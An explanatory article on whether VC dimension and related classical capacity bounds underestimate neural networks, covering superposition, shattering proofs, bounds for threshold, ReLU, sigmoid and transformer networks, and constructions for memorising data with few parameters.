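# Do classical capacity bounds such as VC dimension underestimate what neural networks can represent?

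## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

The capacity of a neural network is, loosely, how much it can fit, store or express. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that a learning machine can label in every possible way. It is named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, two Soviet mathematicians who laid the groundwork for it in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). A cruder measure is the number of adjustable numbers in the machine. Both belong to a theory used to work out how many examples a machine needs before its performance on them is a fair guide to its performance on new ones.

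Since about 2020, researchers who look inside trained networks have reported that a layer of neurons appears to hold many more separate pieces of information about its input than it has neurons, an arrangement they call superposition. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number can be exponentially large, provided that few of the pieces matter for any one input. Whether this means that networks can represent far more than classical bounds such as VC dimension allow depends largely on the word "capacity", which people use for at least three different quantities.

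### Neurons, features and superposition

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A neuron with three inputs has four parameters, and W is the number of parameters in the whole network. Training adjusts the parameters; afterwards they are fixed and only the inputs change.

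A neural network's neurons are arranged in layers. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, m, and their outputs on a given input form the layer's activation vector. If a layer of two neurons outputs 0.9 and 0.2 on some sentence, its activation vector for that sentence is (0.9, 0.2), a point in a plane. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each read 1,000 inputs has 1,001,000 parameters, so a quantity can be many times the layer's width and still be far smaller than its parameter count.

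A feature is a property of the input whose value the activations encode, such as whether a text is a question or whether it is about dogs. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any. Most of this research assumes that each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional space of activation vectors, and that the layer stores features by adding up their directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If "in French" points along (1, 0) and "about dogs" along (0, 1), a French text about dogs produces (1, 1).

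A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features, d, is larger than m, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up traces of others, an error called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose a single number goes up by 1 when a text is in French and down by 1 when it is about dogs. A decoder (the map that reads feature values back from activations) can take a positive number to mean French and a negative one to mean dogs. It is wrong only on French texts about dogs, where the two contributions cancel and it detects neither feature, so errors are rare if such texts are rare.

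Elhage and colleagues use superposition to mean having more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues also require that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. This stricter definition seems better for any argument about capacity, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions, so a million features can be assigned directions in it whether or not they can be recovered. Sparsity, the condition that at most k of the d features are active on any one input, makes recovery plausible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected order of sizes, in which k is much smaller than the number of dimensions m, m is much smaller than d, and d is much smaller than the number of possible patterns of active features. With 10 active features out of 10,000, there are about 3 × 10³³ such patterns.

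People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, which is easier to observe. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several different features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition would explain such a neuron, but so would simpler arrangements. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap and the layer holds no more than before. Partly for this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues could observe superposition directly in their toy networks because they chose the features and could inspect the direction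 of each one.

### The inference and the three counts

Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gave a version of the inference on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024. One implication of the superposition hypothesis, he said, is that "your model is dramatically underparameterized", whereas the usual story about deep learning is that networks have parameters to spare. He offered this as his "very naive take". Butterworth (2025), in *Superposition Without Compression*, reported hearing numerous claims that polysemantic neurons show networks to be underparameterised, and urged caution. His argument was that tangled representations may make up the great majority of the good solutions open to a network, so that training would tend to land on one even when there is room to keep features apart. (A commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objected that the post treated superposition and polysemanticity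 as the same thing.)

Calling a network "underparameterised" differs slightly from saying that the capacity bounds are too low. On Bricken's reading, the network has too few parameters for its task. On the other reading, it holds more than its parameters should allow. Both readings move from a number of features to a number of parameters, and Bricken made this step explicit when he described models packing in more features than they have parameters. The toy models do not show that. One of them stores up to five features in two dimensions, so its features can outnumber its dimensions, but they do not outnumber its parameters. It has ten weights, which it uses both to write the features in and to read them out, and five biases, for a total of fifteen parameters. In this design the parameters always outnumber the features, because each feature adds a bias and one weight per dimension.

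Three quantities need to be kept apart here, and they differ in what one holds fixed while counting.

| What one counts | What stays fixed | What varies | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellings a class can produce | The architecture and a set of inputs | The parameters | Labellings; the VC dimension turns these into a number of examples |
| Features a layer can hold | The parameters | The input | Features |
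| Bits the parameters can store | The architecture and the training method | The training data | Bits |

The labelling count concerns all the networks that different parameter settings could produce. The feature count concerns one trained network as it processes inputs. The bit count concerns how much of the training data someone could in principle reconstruct from the trained parameters. This division is coarse. In the literature on superposition alone, Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that are called capacity or come up in discussions of it, and the VC dimension is not among them.

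These ideas come from different fields. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, working in probability theory, wanted to know when the observed frequencies of many events all converge to their true probabilities at once. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learnability now known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It requires that a learner with a large enough sample find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right, whatever the source of the data. By 1989 others had connected the two by proving that a class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets out this result in full. Superposition came out of attempts to reverse-engineer networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion to early studies of embeddings (the vectors with which a network represents words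 or images). Olah and colleagues used the word in 2020 for a network that spreads a feature over many neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition cleanly and connected it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A hypothesis class is the set of all functions that a given architecture can compute as its parameters vary. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents learning as selection from such a class, which is fixed before the learner looks at the data and picks the function that does best on them. The classical theory is simplest for functions that output yes or no.

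Each rule in the class labels every input yes or no, so there are 2^N possible labellings of N inputs. The class shatters the N inputs if it can produce all 2^N. The growth function, G(N), is the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on any N inputs. The VC dimension, v, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

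Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave two examples that mark the extremes. In the first, the inputs are numbers on a line, and each rule labels numbers yes up to some threshold and no beyond it. The threshold can fall in any of N + 1 places relative to N points, so G(N) = N + 1. These rules can label a single point either way, but they can never label the left of two points no and the right one yes, so v = 1. In the second, each rule labels the points in some open subset of an interval yes and the rest no. These rules can produce every labelling of any finite set of points in the interval, so v is infinite.

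In the standard example, each rule divides the plane with a straight line and labels points yes on one side and no on the other. Three points that do not all lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways. A line that misses their triangle gives all three the same label, which accounts for two labellings, depending on which side counts as yes. A line that cuts off one corner separates it from the other two, and with three corners and two choices of side, this gives the remaining six. Half-planes can therefore produce every labelling of the three points, which means they shatter them.

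Four points always defeat them. Suppose one point lies inside the triangle of the other three, or on its edge. Label that point no and the other three yes. Any half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, and the fourth point with it, so no line will do. If no point lies inside the triangle of the others, the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and its diagonals cross. Label the two ends of one diagonal yes and the two ends of the other no. The yes side must then contain all of the first diagonal and the no side all of the second, which is impossible because the diagonals share a point. So half-planes have VC dimension 3. (In n-dimensional space the same argument, suitably generalised, gives n + 1.)

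If the class shatters even one set of three points, v is at least 3, even though the class cannot shatter three points on a line. For v to be at most 3, the class must shatter no set of four points.

### From counting labellings to a guarantee

Half-planes do not miss by much on four points: in general position they produce 14 of the 16 labellings. But the shortfall compounds as points are added, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives the rate. If a class has finite VC dimension v, then

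$$G(N) \le \binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \dots + \binom{N}{v}.$$

For fixed v, the right-hand side grows polynomially, like N^v, while 2^N grows exponentially. On 100 points, half-planes can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the lemma independently in 1972. *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026), a combinatorics paper that relies on the lemma, credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with an earlier and slightly weaker form.

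The proof is by induction on the number of points, N. Each labelling that the class produces on the first N − 1 points extends to the last point in either one way or both ways, with the last point labelled yes or no. The number of labellings on N points is therefore the number on the first N − 1 points plus the number of those that extend both ways. The labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter any set of v points, because the class would then shatter v + 1 points, those v and the last one. The lemma for N − 1 points therefore bounds the first number using v and the second using v − 1, and Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients combines the two bounds into the sum above.

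What makes the count useful is a problem about selection. If someone fixes a rule in advance, its error rate on N random examples is a fair estimate of its error rate on new ones. A learning procedure picks its rule after seeing the examples, however, and the best performer out of a great many may just have been lucky. The difference between a rule's error on new data and its error on the training data is the generalisation gap. To guard against luck, one wants a limit on the gap that covers every rule in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved such a limit for examples that come independently from a single distribution. Applied to prediction errors, it reads

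$$P(\text{some rule in the class has a gap larger than } \varepsilon) \le 4\,G(2N)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 N/8},$$

provided that N is at least 2/ε². The 2N comes from a neat step in the proof. Nobody knows a rule's true error rate, so the proof replaces it with the error rate on a second, imaginary sample of N examples. On the 2N examples together, the class has at most G(2N) distinct patterns of behaviour, however many rules it contains. For each pattern, a random split into two halves rarely produces very different error rates, and adding up the small chances of failure over all the patterns gives the result.

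If G grew like 2^N, it would outweigh the exponential factor and the inequality would give no useful bound. When v is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma guarantees that G grows only polynomially, and solving for ε gives a gap of order √(v/N), apart from a logarithmic factor that later proofs removed. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* states the bound without that factor as a sample size. A learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of the best rule in the class with probability 1 − δ. The constants in the original inequality are loose. For half-planes at 95% confidence, they allow a gap of about 16 percentage points with 10,000 examples and about 2 points with a million.

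The bound holds for every data distribution, since no term on its right-hand side refers to one. This generality is a major strength, but it also means that the bound ignores any regularity in real data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the guarantee is meaningful only when N is much larger than v. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes finite VC dimension as a tight characterisation of what is learnable under every distribution, but describes the resulting guarantees as often too coarse for deep learning.

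The number of bits needed to specify one function in a finite class limits how many points the class can shatter. To shatter v points, a class must produce all 2^v labellings of them, and each function produces only one. A class of M functions can therefore shatter v points only if 2^v ≤ M, or v ≤ log₂ M.

A real computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so every network on it belongs to a finite class. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) settings, so its VC dimension is at most bW. The toy model with fifteen parameters, stored at 32 bits each, cannot shatter more than 480 points, whatever yes/no rule is applied to its output. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters cannot shatter more than 16 billion. The argument does not use the number of features in a layer. How close a network comes to the bound depends on its architecture.

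## How large is the VC dimension of a neural network?

The smallest possible network is a linear threshold unit, a single neuron that outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is positive and no otherwise. With m inputs, it has m + 1 parameters. Its boundary is the m-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane, so its VC dimension is also m + 1. A lecture slide from the University of Toronto calls this match "just a coincidence", and parameter count is not a reliable measure of capacity in larger networks, where the VC dimension is often much larger than the number of parameters.

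### Counting the labellings of one unit

For a single unit there is an exact count. Take N points in m-dimensional space in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. The number of labellings that the unit can produce is

$$G(N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

The formula is called Cover's function-counting theorem, after the information theorist Thomas Cover. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover credited several earlier authors with versions of it and traced their proofs back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Cover counted boundaries through the origin, for which the sum has one fewer term. The form above allows any flat boundary, and *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains that this amounts to adding one dimension. According to a lemma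 in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), points in special positions never produce more labellings than this, so the formula is the growth function.

In the plane, m is 2, so the formula gives 2(1 + 2 + 1) = 8 labellings of three points and 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of four, which matches the half-plane example in the previous section. For ten points it gives 2(1 + 9 + 36) = 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings. For 100 points it gives 9,902, compared with the Sauer–Shelah upper bound of 166,751.

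Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time, like the proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Suppose a fourth point is added to three points in the plane, which have eight labellings. A labelling of the three points can be extended with either label for the fourth exactly when some line that produces it passes through the fourth point, because shifting that line slightly puts the point on either side. Requiring the line to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of these labellings equals the number for three points on a line, which is six. Four points in the plane therefore have 8 + 6 = 14 labellings. In general, the count for N + 1 points in m dimensions is the count for N points in m dimensions plus the count for N points in m − 1 dimensions, and applying this rule repeatedly produces the formula.

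When N is at most m + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N. At N = m + 2 it lacks one, and the unit can produce all but two labellings. The VC dimension is therefore m + 1, the largest N for which no labelling is missing. Cover, who was more interested in random labellings, showed that with twice as many points as parameters, the unit can produce exactly half of all labellings (32 of 64 for six points in the plane). When the number of inputs is large, almost every random labelling is possible slightly below two points per parameter, and almost none is possible slightly above it. Cover took this to mean that a threshold unit has a natural capacity of two random patterns per weight. By either measure, the capacity of a single unit is proportional to its parameter count.

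Cover's argument also applies to curved boundaries, as long as the rule is linear in its parameters. For example, a unit that receives x², xy and y² as well as x and y can separate points in the plane with ellipses and hyperbolas. It has six parameters and a VC dimension of six.

Parameters can also be redundant. If every neuron outputs its weighted sum without applying a nonlinear function, any stack of layers computes a single linear function of the input. A network with 1,000 inputs and ten such layers of 1,000 neurons, followed by a threshold, has about ten million parameters but a VC dimension of 1,001.

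### A single parameter with infinite VC dimension

A family of rules that are not linear in their parameters can have a VC dimension much larger than its number of parameters. Suppose each rule labels a number x yes if sin(ωx) is positive and no if it is negative. The only parameter, ω, sets how fast the wave oscillates. *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a tutorial from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, proves that this family shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

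The proof uses the points 2π/10, 2π/100, 2π/1000 and so on. The value of ω for a given labelling comes from a number whose tens digit is 1 if the first point should be no and 0 if it should be yes. The hundreds digit encodes the second point's label in the same way, and so on. Adding 1 to this number and halving the result gives ω. For the labels yes, no, no, yes, the number is 1,100, so ω is 1,101/2 = 550.5.

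At the four points, ωx is 110.1, 11.01, 1.101 and 0.1101 times π. The sine of a multiple of π is positive if the whole part of the multiple is even and negative if it is odd. The whole parts are 110, 11, 1 and 0, so the labels are yes, no, no, yes. At each point, dividing by a power of ten puts that point's digit just before the decimal point, and that digit determines whether the whole part is even or odd. The extra 1 keeps the multiple from being a whole number, where the sine would be zero.

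In effect, ω stores a list of labels and the sine function retrieves one of them. Storing N labels takes about N digits, so the VC dimension is infinite only because ω can have any number of digits. If ω were stored in 32 bits, the sine classifiers could shatter at most 32 points, by the counting argument at the end of the previous section.

The family cannot shatter every set of points. For example, no choice of ω gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels yes, yes, no, yes. But a class needs to shatter only one set of each size to have infinite VC dimension. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so no algorithm can learn this one-parameter family under every distribution, whereas some algorithm can learn threshold networks with a million parameters.

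### How the activation function changes the answer

Neural networks mostly fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its total. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves the sharpest known bounds for ReLU networks and collects bounds for several related kinds of network. In the table, U is the number of neurons in the network and L is the number of layers. The entries omit constant factors. At least one architecture of the given size reaches the lower figure, and none exceeds the upper figure.

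| Activation function | Best architecture reaches at least | No architecture exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (yes/no) | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL log(W/L) | WU, and also WL² + WL log W |
| Sigmoid (a smooth step) | W² | W²U² |

O(f) means "at most a constant times f", Ω(f) means "at least a constant times f", and Θ(f) means both. The VC dimension of threshold networks is thus Θ(W log W). The upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks differ only in the logarithmic factor, and they are of the same order unless L is nearly as large as W.

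Cover proved the upper bound for threshold networks in the 1960s, and Eric Baum and David Haussler proved it again in 1989. The argument extends the count for one unit. A first-layer unit with w parameters can label N fixed examples in at most (eN)^w ways, where e is about 2.718. Once the first-layer outputs are fixed, each second-layer unit also receives N fixed inputs, so the same limit applies, and so on through the network. Multiplying over all the units gives at most (eN)^W labellings. If the network shatters the N examples, then 2^N ≤ (eN)^W, so N is at most W log₂(eN) and therefore of order W log W or less.

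In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, Maass (1994) constructed networks whose VC dimension exceeds the combined VC dimensions of their units. Many researchers had suspected that the logarithm was an artefact of the proof and that the true limit was proportional to W, and according to Maass, such networks had been hard to imagine. Their adjustable weights are whole numbers from 1 to n. One threshold unit checks whether a number computed from the input is at least as large as the weight, and another checks whether it is at most as large. Both output yes only if the number equals the weight, so the network's behaviour depends on the weight's exact value, and each weight contributes about log₂ n useful bits.

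For n a power of two, Maass's network has at most 17n² connections and a VC dimension of at least n² log₂ n. The VC dimension bound grows faster than the number of connections, but only by a logarithmic factor. By his own count of the connections, the guaranteed VC dimension exceeds their number only once n reaches 131,072, when the network has about 275 billion connections. The logarithmic factor therefore matters little for threshold networks of ordinary size, and less than the factor of L in the ReLU bounds.

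### Why depth counts in the upper bound

The proof of the upper bound for ReLU networks holds the inputs fixed and treats the parameters as variables. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has one input x, two ReLU neurons and four weights:

$$y = w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + w_4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x).$$

Set x = 1. If w₁ and w₂ are both positive, both neurons are on and y = w₁w₃ + w₂w₄. If only w₁ is positive, y = w₁w₃. If only w₂ is positive, y = w₂w₄, and if neither is, y = 0. The signs of w₁ and w₂ split the parameter space into four regions, and within each region the output is a polynomial in the parameters.

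A larger network on N examples has many more regions, and the proof needs a limit on their number. It comes from a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968. Take N polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with N at least W. As the variables range over all real values, each polynomial is sometimes positive and sometimes not. The number of different combinations of signs is at most

$$2\left(\frac{2eND}{W}\right)^{W}.$$

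This is because each polynomial is zero along some surface, the surfaces cut the space into pieces, and no polynomial changes sign inside a piece. For polynomials of degree 1, the surfaces are flat and Cover's formula gives the exact count. For half-planes and 100 points, Warren's bound allows about 12 million labellings, while the true number is 9,902. This looseness has little effect on the resulting bound on the VC dimension, which depends on the logarithm of the count.

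The proof then goes through the network layer by layer.

1. For each example, the total arriving at a first-layer neuron is a linear function of the parameters. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns of all these totals, and so the number of regions in which every first-layer neuron is definitely on or definitely off for every example.
2. Inside one region, the outputs of the first layer are polynomials, so the totals arriving at the second layer are polynomials of degree 2. Their signs cut the region into smaller ones, and Warren's theorem limits how many.
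3. Each further layer raises the degree by one and subdivides the regions again. In the end, the network's output on each example is a polynomial of degree L in each region. The labels are the signs of these polynomials, and a last use of Warren's theorem counts them.

Multiplying the counts gives

$$G(N) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2eN\,i\,u_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i},$$

where u_i is the number of neurons in layer i and W_i is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. The exponents add up to at most LW. Setting the right-hand side against 2^N, as before, shows that a shattered set has at most order WL log W points.

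The factor L comes from the exponents. In a threshold network, the outputs of a layer are constant within a region, so the earlier parameters no longer affect later layers there and each parameter counts once. The output of an active ReLU still varies with the earlier parameters, so each parameter counts again at every later layer, and those near the input count most often. Earlier bounds had missed this asymmetry. Bartlett and colleagues accounted for it by replacing L with an "effective depth", which is close to 1 if most parameters are near the output and of order L if they are near the input or spread evenly.

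### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

An upper bound might be far above the true value, so one also needs networks whose VC dimension comes close to it. The usual construction, called bit extraction, works like the sine family. It stores labels in the digits of the weights and uses the rest of the network to read them out.

Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* gives a simple construction. It stores n² digits in n weights, each a binary fraction with n digits. The inputs are pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 1 to n, and the network outputs digit x of weight y. Each of the n² pairs has its own digit, and since one can choose every digit freely, the network shatters all the pairs. To read the digits of a weight, the network compares the weight with ½, records 1 if it is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, doubles it, subtracts the recorded digit, and repeats these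 steps on the result. For the binary fraction 0.101, or 0.625 in decimal, the first round records 1 and leaves 0.25, the second records 0 and leaves 0.5, and the third records 1. The complete network has 19n − 13 weights, so with n = 100 it shatters 10,000 points using 1,887 weights.

Their network mixes threshold neurons with linear ones and reaches a VC dimension of order W², whereas purely linear networks have at most W and pure threshold networks have order W log W. The linear neurons carry a many-digit number from layer to layer and the threshold neurons read its digits, and neither kind can do both.

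ReLU neurons can read binary digits stored in a network's weights, but each layer can read only a limited number, so the number of useful digits depends on the depth. An earlier construction by Bartlett and two other colleagues read one digit at a time, so L layers could read about L digits from each of about W weights, for a VC dimension of order WL. The 2017 version reads r digits at once. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and uses a small group of neurons for each part to detect whether the stored number lies there. This takes more neurons per step but fewer steps. With the best choice of r, the network can read about L log(W/L) digits per weight, which gives the lower bound of WL log(W/L).

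Bartlett and colleagues also showed that this method cannot give a larger lower bound. The last binary digit of a whole number is 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd, so a network that reads this digit must switch its output between 0 and 1 at every step. With B digits, that is 2^B − 1 switches. But the output of a piecewise linear network with one input is made of straight segments, and W parameters in L layers can produce only on the order of (W/L)^L of them, apart from a constant factor inside the brackets. B therefore cannot exceed order L log(W/L). Piecewise polynomial networks have a larger gap between the upper and lower bounds, and raising the lower bound to close it will take a different method.

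### A network with 100 million parameters

Suppose a ReLU network has W = 10⁸ parameters and L = 12 layers. Then WL is 1.2 × 10⁹ and log₂ W is about 27, so the upper bound, ignoring constants, is about 3 × 10¹⁰, or roughly 300 times the number of parameters. The lower bound replaces log₂ W with log₂(W/L), which is about 23, so it is nearly as large.

The constants matter. For a network with eleven hidden layers of about 3,000 ReLUs each and an output neuron, the effective depth is 7, and the full inequality in Bartlett and colleagues' paper gives a VC dimension of at most 1.8 × 10¹⁰. Their bit-extraction network, with the same number of parameters and no more than twelve layers, shatters about 1.7 × 10⁹ points, or 17 per parameter. Its design is artificial, with tens of millions of inputs and most of its weights in the first layer, and nobody has shown that a network with its weights spread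 evenly across layers does as well.

Even so, for some networks of this size, classical theory allows at least 17 labelled examples per parameter rather than one. But the theory assumes exact real numbers. With 32 bits per parameter, the ceiling from the previous section is 3.2 × 10⁹, well below 3 × 10¹⁰. The next section covers what finite precision allows.

### Smooth activation functions

Koiran and Sontag extended their result to networks that use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sigmoid looks like a threshold when viewed at a large scale and like a straight line near its centre. With some very large weights and some very small ones, a network of sigmoids can therefore approximate their mixed network on any finite set of inputs, so some sigmoid networks have a VC dimension of order W². This settled the open question of whether the W log W limit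 for threshold networks also held for the smooth networks that people actually trained.

The upper bound is harder to prove because the output of a sigmoid network is not a polynomial in any region of parameter space, so Warren's theorem does not apply. Earlier work had used mathematical logic to prove that the VC dimension is finite, but gave no usable bound. Karpinski and Macintyre obtained the first polynomial bound in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*. They replaced Warren's theorem with one by Askold Khovanskii, which limits the number of pieces in sets defined by equations that contain exponentials. Their bound is of order (WU)², or W⁴ in terms of the number of parameters alone. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) still cites a bound of this form as the general one for sigmoid networks.

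For a network like the one above, with about 33,000 neurons, (WU)² is roughly 10²⁵. It seems unlikely that replacing ReLUs with sigmoids really multiplies the capacity by anything like 10¹⁵. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) takes a similar view of its own bounds, for networks that operate on graphs. These grow like W⁴ for smooth activations, compared with W log W for piecewise polynomial ones, and the paper puts the difference down to the likely limits of current mathematics. (Pfaffian functions are a family that includes the sigmoid. Their derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves: for the sigmoid σ, the derivative is σ − σ².)

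Karpinski and Macintyre mention that a network can have infinite VC dimension even when its activation function is smooth, steadily increasing and only slightly more general than the sigmoid.

### Transformers

Large language models use the transformer architecture, which reads a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one activation vector for each position. In every layer, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, and an operation called attention combines information from different positions according to a score computed for every pair. All positions share the same parameters, so the number of parameters W does not grow with T, but the VC dimension still might.

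Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that the VC dimension of transformers grows slowly with context length. For W parameters, L layers and a context of T tokens, their upper bound is O(LW log(TW)), and some transformers reach Ω(LW log(TW/L)). With 10⁸ parameters and 12 layers, lengthening the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises the upper bound by about 27%, from 4.4 × 10¹⁰ to 5.6 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

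The result assumes hard attention. In an ordinary transformer, each position takes a weighted average over the positions it can see, using softmax, which makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With hard attention, each position uses only the position with the highest score, or averages over those that tie. This is a discrete choice, like a ReLU being on or off, so the layer-by-layer proof carries over. The signs of the differences between scores determine which position has the highest score, and these differences are polynomials in the parameters wherever the earlier choices are fixed. Each of the T positions has about T² differences, so the number of polynomials includes a factor of T³. Warren's theorem and the final logarithm reduce this to a factor of log T.

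For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues used the context as a lookup table. Suppose T = 1,025. There are 1,024 ways to label ten examples yes or no, and 1,024 positions of the context can list them all, one per position. The parameters can then give the ten examples any desired labels by specifying only the position of the right entry. Attention fetches that entry, and each example indicates which of the ten labels to output. One lookup therefore supplies about log₂ T labels. A transformer can make a lookup in each of its L layers, and about W parameters can each hold a separate list of L positions, packed together as the digits of one number. This gives a total of order WL log T, and the rest of the lower bound comes from the ordinary ReLU bound. Yang and colleagues thus showed that log T multiplies WL, whereas an earlier lower bound had established only that the VC dimension grows with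 log T when the number of parameters is fixed, which left open the possibility that context length makes only a small addition.

The same kind of bound applies when a transformer writes out intermediate steps before its answer, as reasoning models do. If the training examples include all the steps, the number of examples needed for training grows in the same way, except that the number of generated tokens is added to T inside the logarithm.

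Softmax is harder to analyse because it uses exponentials. A softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference, so a softmax transformer can imitate a sigmoid network and is at least as hard to analyse. Yang and colleagues knew of no upper bound for softmax transformers tighter than a power of T. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) uses a bound that depends on the number of parameters, arithmetic operations and exponentials, and acknowledges that it should be tighter.

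In September 2026, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, by Dooley, Yang and colleagues, bounded the VC dimension of transformers with softmax attention, any number of layers and the normalisation steps that Yang, Srebro and Li had left out. The upper bound is O(T⁴) and the lower bound is Ω(T), where T is the length of the input. The size of the transformer is fixed and affects only the hidden constants, so the bounds show how capacity grows with T but not how it grows with W or L.

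The fourth power comes from Khovanskii's theorem. Attention computes about T² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the logarithm of the number of pieces grows with the square of the number of exponentials. The lower bound comes from a transformer constructed by Dooley and colleagues that can compute any function of the number of ones in a binary input. That number can be anything from 0 to T, so the transformer shatters a set of T + 1 inputs, one for each count. However, it needs a different positional encoding (the vectors that mark each token's position) for each function. Yang, Srebro and Li kept the positional encoding fixed, so the linear growth here does not by itself show that softmax gives more capacity than hard attention.

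An upper bound on VC dimension also limits what a network can do. Consider functions of strings of length T over six symbols that depend only on how often each symbol occurs. The class of all such functions has a VC dimension of order T⁵, which eventually exceeds any multiple of T⁴, so no transformer of fixed size can compute all of them for long inputs, even with new parameters for each length. In a related result, Dooley and colleagues showed that a transformer given a real number as part of its input cannot read binary digits whose position grows faster than T⁴. These networks can therefore make only limited use of the infinite precision that the theory allows, whereas the sine family can read a digit at any position.

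They also considered a trained transformer, whose parameters are fixed. Part of the input then acts as the parameters, and the "split" VC dimension is the largest number of settings of the remaining input that can be labeled in every possible way by varying that part. For example, a one-layer transformer can read a string of T − 1 bits followed by a position number and output the bit at that position. Changing the string can give the T − 1 positions any labels, so the split VC dimension is at least T − 1. The upper bound is of order T⁶, though with a finite alphabet the dimension cannot exceed T times the logarithm of the number of symbols.

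The gap between T and T⁴ may be due more to the proof than to the transformers. Dooley and colleagues point out that a similar gap for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, has remained open since 1998.

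## How much can a network memorise?

The VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of inputs, and the networks in the previous section that come close to their bounds do so on inputs their designers chose. Memorisation has to work on arbitrary data. A network memorises N labelled examples if some setting of its parameters gives every example its label. Its memorisation capacity is the number of arbitrary examples, or bits, that it can store this way. A network that cannot shatter any set of N points cannot memorise every set of N points, so VC bounds also limit memorisation.

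### Memorising N points with about √N parameters

The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order W², whatever its depth. Memorising N examples therefore takes at least on the order of √N parameters, or about 1,000 for a million examples. For decades the known constructions needed far more. In 1988 Eric Baum showed that a single hidden layer of about N/n threshold neurons can label N points with n coordinates each. Since each neuron has n + 1 parameters, this comes to about N parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that about √N parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the points lie some minimum distance apart.

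The network is only 12 neurons wide, but its depth is of order √N, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million examples with yes/no labels, it works roughly as follows.

1. Two layers project the points onto a line, so that each example becomes a single number, and stretch the line until any two of these numbers differ by at least 2.
2. The designer divides the line into about 4,460 intervals of 224 examples and writes two very long whole numbers for each interval into the weights. One lists the positions of the 224 examples and the other lists their labels in the same order. Given an input, the network fetches the two numbers for its interval.
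3. The remaining layers use bit extraction to read the list of positions entry by entry. When an entry matches the input, the network outputs the label at the same place in the other list.

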